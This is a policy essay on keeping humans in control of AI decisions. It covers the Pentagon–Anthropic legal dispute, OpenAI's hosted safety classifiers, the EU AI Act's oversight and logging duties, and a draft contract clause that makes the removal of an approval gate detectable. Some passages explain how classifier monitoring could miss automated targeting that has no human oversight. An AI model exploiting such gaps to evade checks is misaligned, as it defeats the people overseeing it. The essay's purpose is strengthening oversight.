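The government's argument is stronger against a company that wants to direct operations than against one that declines to sell its product for a particular use. "All lawful uses" also leaves most of the decision about autonomous weapons to the Pentagon, because American law does not ban them and the department can rewrite its own Directive 3000.09. If elected authorities should decide, the obvious way is by statute, which neither a supplier nor a defense secretary could set aside alone.

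### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, striking down one designation, the government-wide ban, and the order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. By then the government no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so the ruling did not oblige it to accept Anthropic's terms.

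The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that somebody may "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as intended, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic replied that it had no kill switch. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use models "trapped in amber".

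Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at subversion and deceit, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. This is the most important consequence for oversight commitments, because on the majority's reading, a supplier that insists that a human decide can be put in the same legal category as a saboteur. Anthropic says the March designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which few suppliers could afford.

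On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the majority had relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words showed that it had different threats in mind. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would.

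Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic by September. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the rest would soon follow.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among the company's red lines. The contract wording OpenAI published is weaker. The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", but may not use it to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

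That clause adds little to the existing rules, because it applies only where another rule already requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike, so a weapon could fire without approval and still comply with both the directive and the contract.

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so that later changes could not loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. A sentence about testing cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. The missing date could matter because the White House ordered a revision of the directive in June. On 2 March OpenAI announced additional wording on domestic surveillance, but none on weapons.

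OpenAI relies more on where the model runs. It argues that other companies depended mainly on usage policies, and the California order confirms this for Anthropic.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Contract bans lethal autonomous warfare | Contract bans independent control only where another rule requires a human |
| Who runs the model | The Pentagon or its contractors | OpenAI, in the cloud |
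| Checks on requests | Risk scores that Anthropic cannot see | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Supplier's staff | No direct view of how the Pentagon uses the model | Engineers with security clearance work alongside the users |

### Letting the supplier hold the setting

When a supplier hosts a model, the customer never receives a copy. Each request goes to servers that run the supplier's software, which can check the request before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the customer. OpenAI calls these checks its safety stack and says it keeps full control of them.

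Suppose an officer writes a program that asks the model which of four vehicles to strike and forwards the answer to a drone. If OpenAI's classifier detects this, it can block the request. The classifier has an advantage over a contract clause because it runs on a system that OpenAI controls, so the officer cannot turn it off.

OpenAI also claims that its cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model running on the weapon itself. Some weapons do need one, such as a gun that must shoot down an incoming missile before a distant server could reply, or a drone whose radio link is jammed. But a drone with a working link can send a picture to a data centre and receive a target two seconds later. The model could also pick fifty targets before launch, and much simpler software on the drones could then find them. In both cases the model would stay in the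 cloud, and no person would have chosen the targets.

The classifier might not detect that human oversight has been switched off, because a request to rank four vehicles by threat looks the same whether an analyst reads the answer or a program sends it to a drone. OpenAI sees the question and the answer, but not necessarily what happens next. It could demand signed proof of an officer's approval before releasing each answer, but that would give it much the same role that the Pentagon refused to give Anthropic.

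According to a press report described in the California order, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo. Amodei runs a competitor, and the phrase seems too harsh, because hosting gives a supplier information and control that Anthropic did not have. A more serious problem is that the published terms do not specify what happens when the safety stack refuses a lawful request. On the day it published Biddle's article, The Intercept also reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for AI designed to rarely refuse requests. Under the June White House memorandum, agencies must also prevent companies from materially altering military AI without the government's approval. If a stricter classifier counts as a material alteration, OpenAI might need the Pentagon's permission to tighten its own checks.

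OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. It would first have to discover the breach and then consider what happened to Anthropic.

A supplier that controls the setting can also loosen it. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it changed the starting mode for many companies in one day. If the wholesaler's payment software ran on its supplier's servers, the wholesaler could not switch off the clerk's approval on its own, but the supplier could switch it off for every customer, so the bank would also want a promise from the supplier.

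### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act would not have helped in the Pentagon's dispute, even in Europe, because it excludes military uses. For civilian uses, it has an advantage over a contract because the supplier and the customer cannot agree to waive it.

The Act's oversight rules cover systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, decides who gets credit or identifies people by their faces. They don't cover software that pays invoices, but they would apply if the wholesaler opened a shop in Dublin and bought software that reads job applications and proposes which to reject.

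Article 14 requires the supplier to design the software so that people can oversee it effectively. The shop's manager must be able to understand its limits, watch for her own tendency to defer to it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the risk and the system's autonomy. But the article does not generally require her to approve each decision, so the software might comply with her on the loop, where it rejects applicants by itself while she watches and steps in when necessary.

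The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Suppose a football club uses such a system, where the law allows it, to spot banned fans. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before a steward turns anybody away, which makes this a true approval gate. But if EU or national lawmakers consider the two-person requirement disproportionate, they can lift it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do the most harm.

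Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the log must identify the people who verified each result, so a missing second name would be evidence of a breach. Other high-risk systems must be able to log events that help to identify risks or "a substantial modification", which arguably includes somebody switching off approval. The article does not explicitly require a tamper-evident log.

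Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The Dublin shop would have to follow the supplier's instructions, give the oversight role to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor how the software works. It would also have to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

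None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment and biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts.

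### Is switching approval off a substantial modification?

A high-risk system that is substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system goes on sale that the supplier did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. Whether turning off human approval qualifies depends on what the supplier assessed and what oversight remains.

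| Change to the recruitment software | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The shop selects a no-approval mode that the supplier had assessed | No, because the supplier planned for it |
| The shop turns off approval against the supplier's instructions | Unclear, but it breaches Article 26 anyway |
| The shop's programmer removes the manager's ability to reverse or stop rejections | Probably, if nobody can oversee the software any more |
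| The supplier removes that ability in an unplanned update | Probably, for the same reason |

The second row is the difficult one. A regulator could argue that the supplier relied on the manager's approval to comply with Article 14, so removing it affects compliance. The shop could answer that it only used a switch that came with the product, and that the manager could still oversee the software by turning approval back on. That answer is more convincing if the manager still watches the decisions and can reverse them, but weak if approval was the only safeguard in the original assessment. The Act requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modifications, and this would be a useful case to include.

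If removing human oversight counted as a substantial modification, the Act would treat the shop as the system's provider, with the duties that normally fall on the company that made it. That might deter a manager who only wanted to save an hour a day. But providers assess most of the listed high-risk systems themselves, so the shop could end up reviewing its own decision.

The definition also gives suppliers a reason to include a no-approval mode in the first assessment. A customer could then switch to that mode at any time without a new assessment, much as an operator can select an autonomous mode that the Pentagon's reviewers have already approved. The supplier would still have to show that the mode complied, so the quality of the first assessment matters more than the rule about changes.

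### A clause whose breach somebody can detect

Since the Act does not cover the wholesaler's payments, the bank would have to rely on a contract. Suppose the current one states that "a human will review decisions". The wholesaler could switch off its approval gate, have the clerk glance at a list of payments each Friday and claim that it had kept its promise. The bank could instead ask for this:

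1. **Actions.** This clause covers every payment above £1,000 and every first payment to a new bank account, if an automated system proposes or sends it. Payments towards one invoice count as one payment.
2. **Gate.** The system must not send a covered payment until a member of the finance team has approved the payee, account number and amount. If nobody answers, the system must not pay.
3. **Control.** Only the finance director and the bank, acting together, may remove the gate, add an exemption or change who can approve.
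4. **Notice.** The company will tell the bank seven days before any such change. If a change happens without notice, including through a supplier's update, the company will report it within a day of discovering it.
5. **Figures.** Each month the company will report how many payments it made, how many a person approved, how many a person rejected, and how many covered payments went out without approval.
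6. **Records.** The bank's auditor may inspect the approval log and the history of the settings on two days' notice.
7. **Penalty.** The company will pay £2,000 for each change that breaks this clause and £100 for each covered payment sent without approval, even if no money is lost.

The first part prevents an argument about what counts as a decision and stops an agent from splitting the £4,180 invoice into five payments that each fall below the limit. The second part rules out the Friday review, because the money must not leave before she answers. It also prevents her silence from counting as approval once a time limit passes.

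Without the third part, the finance director could remove the clerk on their own or with only a subordinate's agreement. The notice period gives the bank time to object or to stop accepting the agent's payments. Including suppliers' updates covers cases where an update changes a default.

The monthly figures can reveal a change that nobody reported. If the clerk approved 240 of 900 payments in June and 35 of 900 in July, the bank would want to know why. The wholesaler could invent the figures, so the auditor needs the approval log to compare with the bank's own list of transfers. The auditor also needs the settings history to find brief changes between inspections.

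The penalty is the part contracts are most likely to lack. Damages for breach of contract normally compensate for a loss. If the wholesaler switched off approval for a week and every payment was correct, the bank would have lost nothing and could recover little or nothing. Under the new clause, the wholesaler would owe £8,000 for a week with 60 covered payments, while the clerk would have saved about three hours. But the UK Supreme Court held in *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015) that a sum payable on breach is unenforceable if it is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest. A bank has an obvious interest in preventing fraud, but a fine of £1 million for a ten-second change would probably be unenforceable.

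This clause cannot make the clerk read what she approves, so the bank might also want the test with planted false invoices.

A military customer would reject several of these parts, especially the supplier's right to approve changes and see the records. But the notices and figures could go to the legislature instead, in classified form if necessary. Congress already receives notice when the Pentagon waives its review of an autonomous weapon, though not when a unit changes a weapon's mode. Extending that duty to mode changes would fit the government's own argument, because elected representatives would learn that someone had switched off human oversight, and no company would have a veto.
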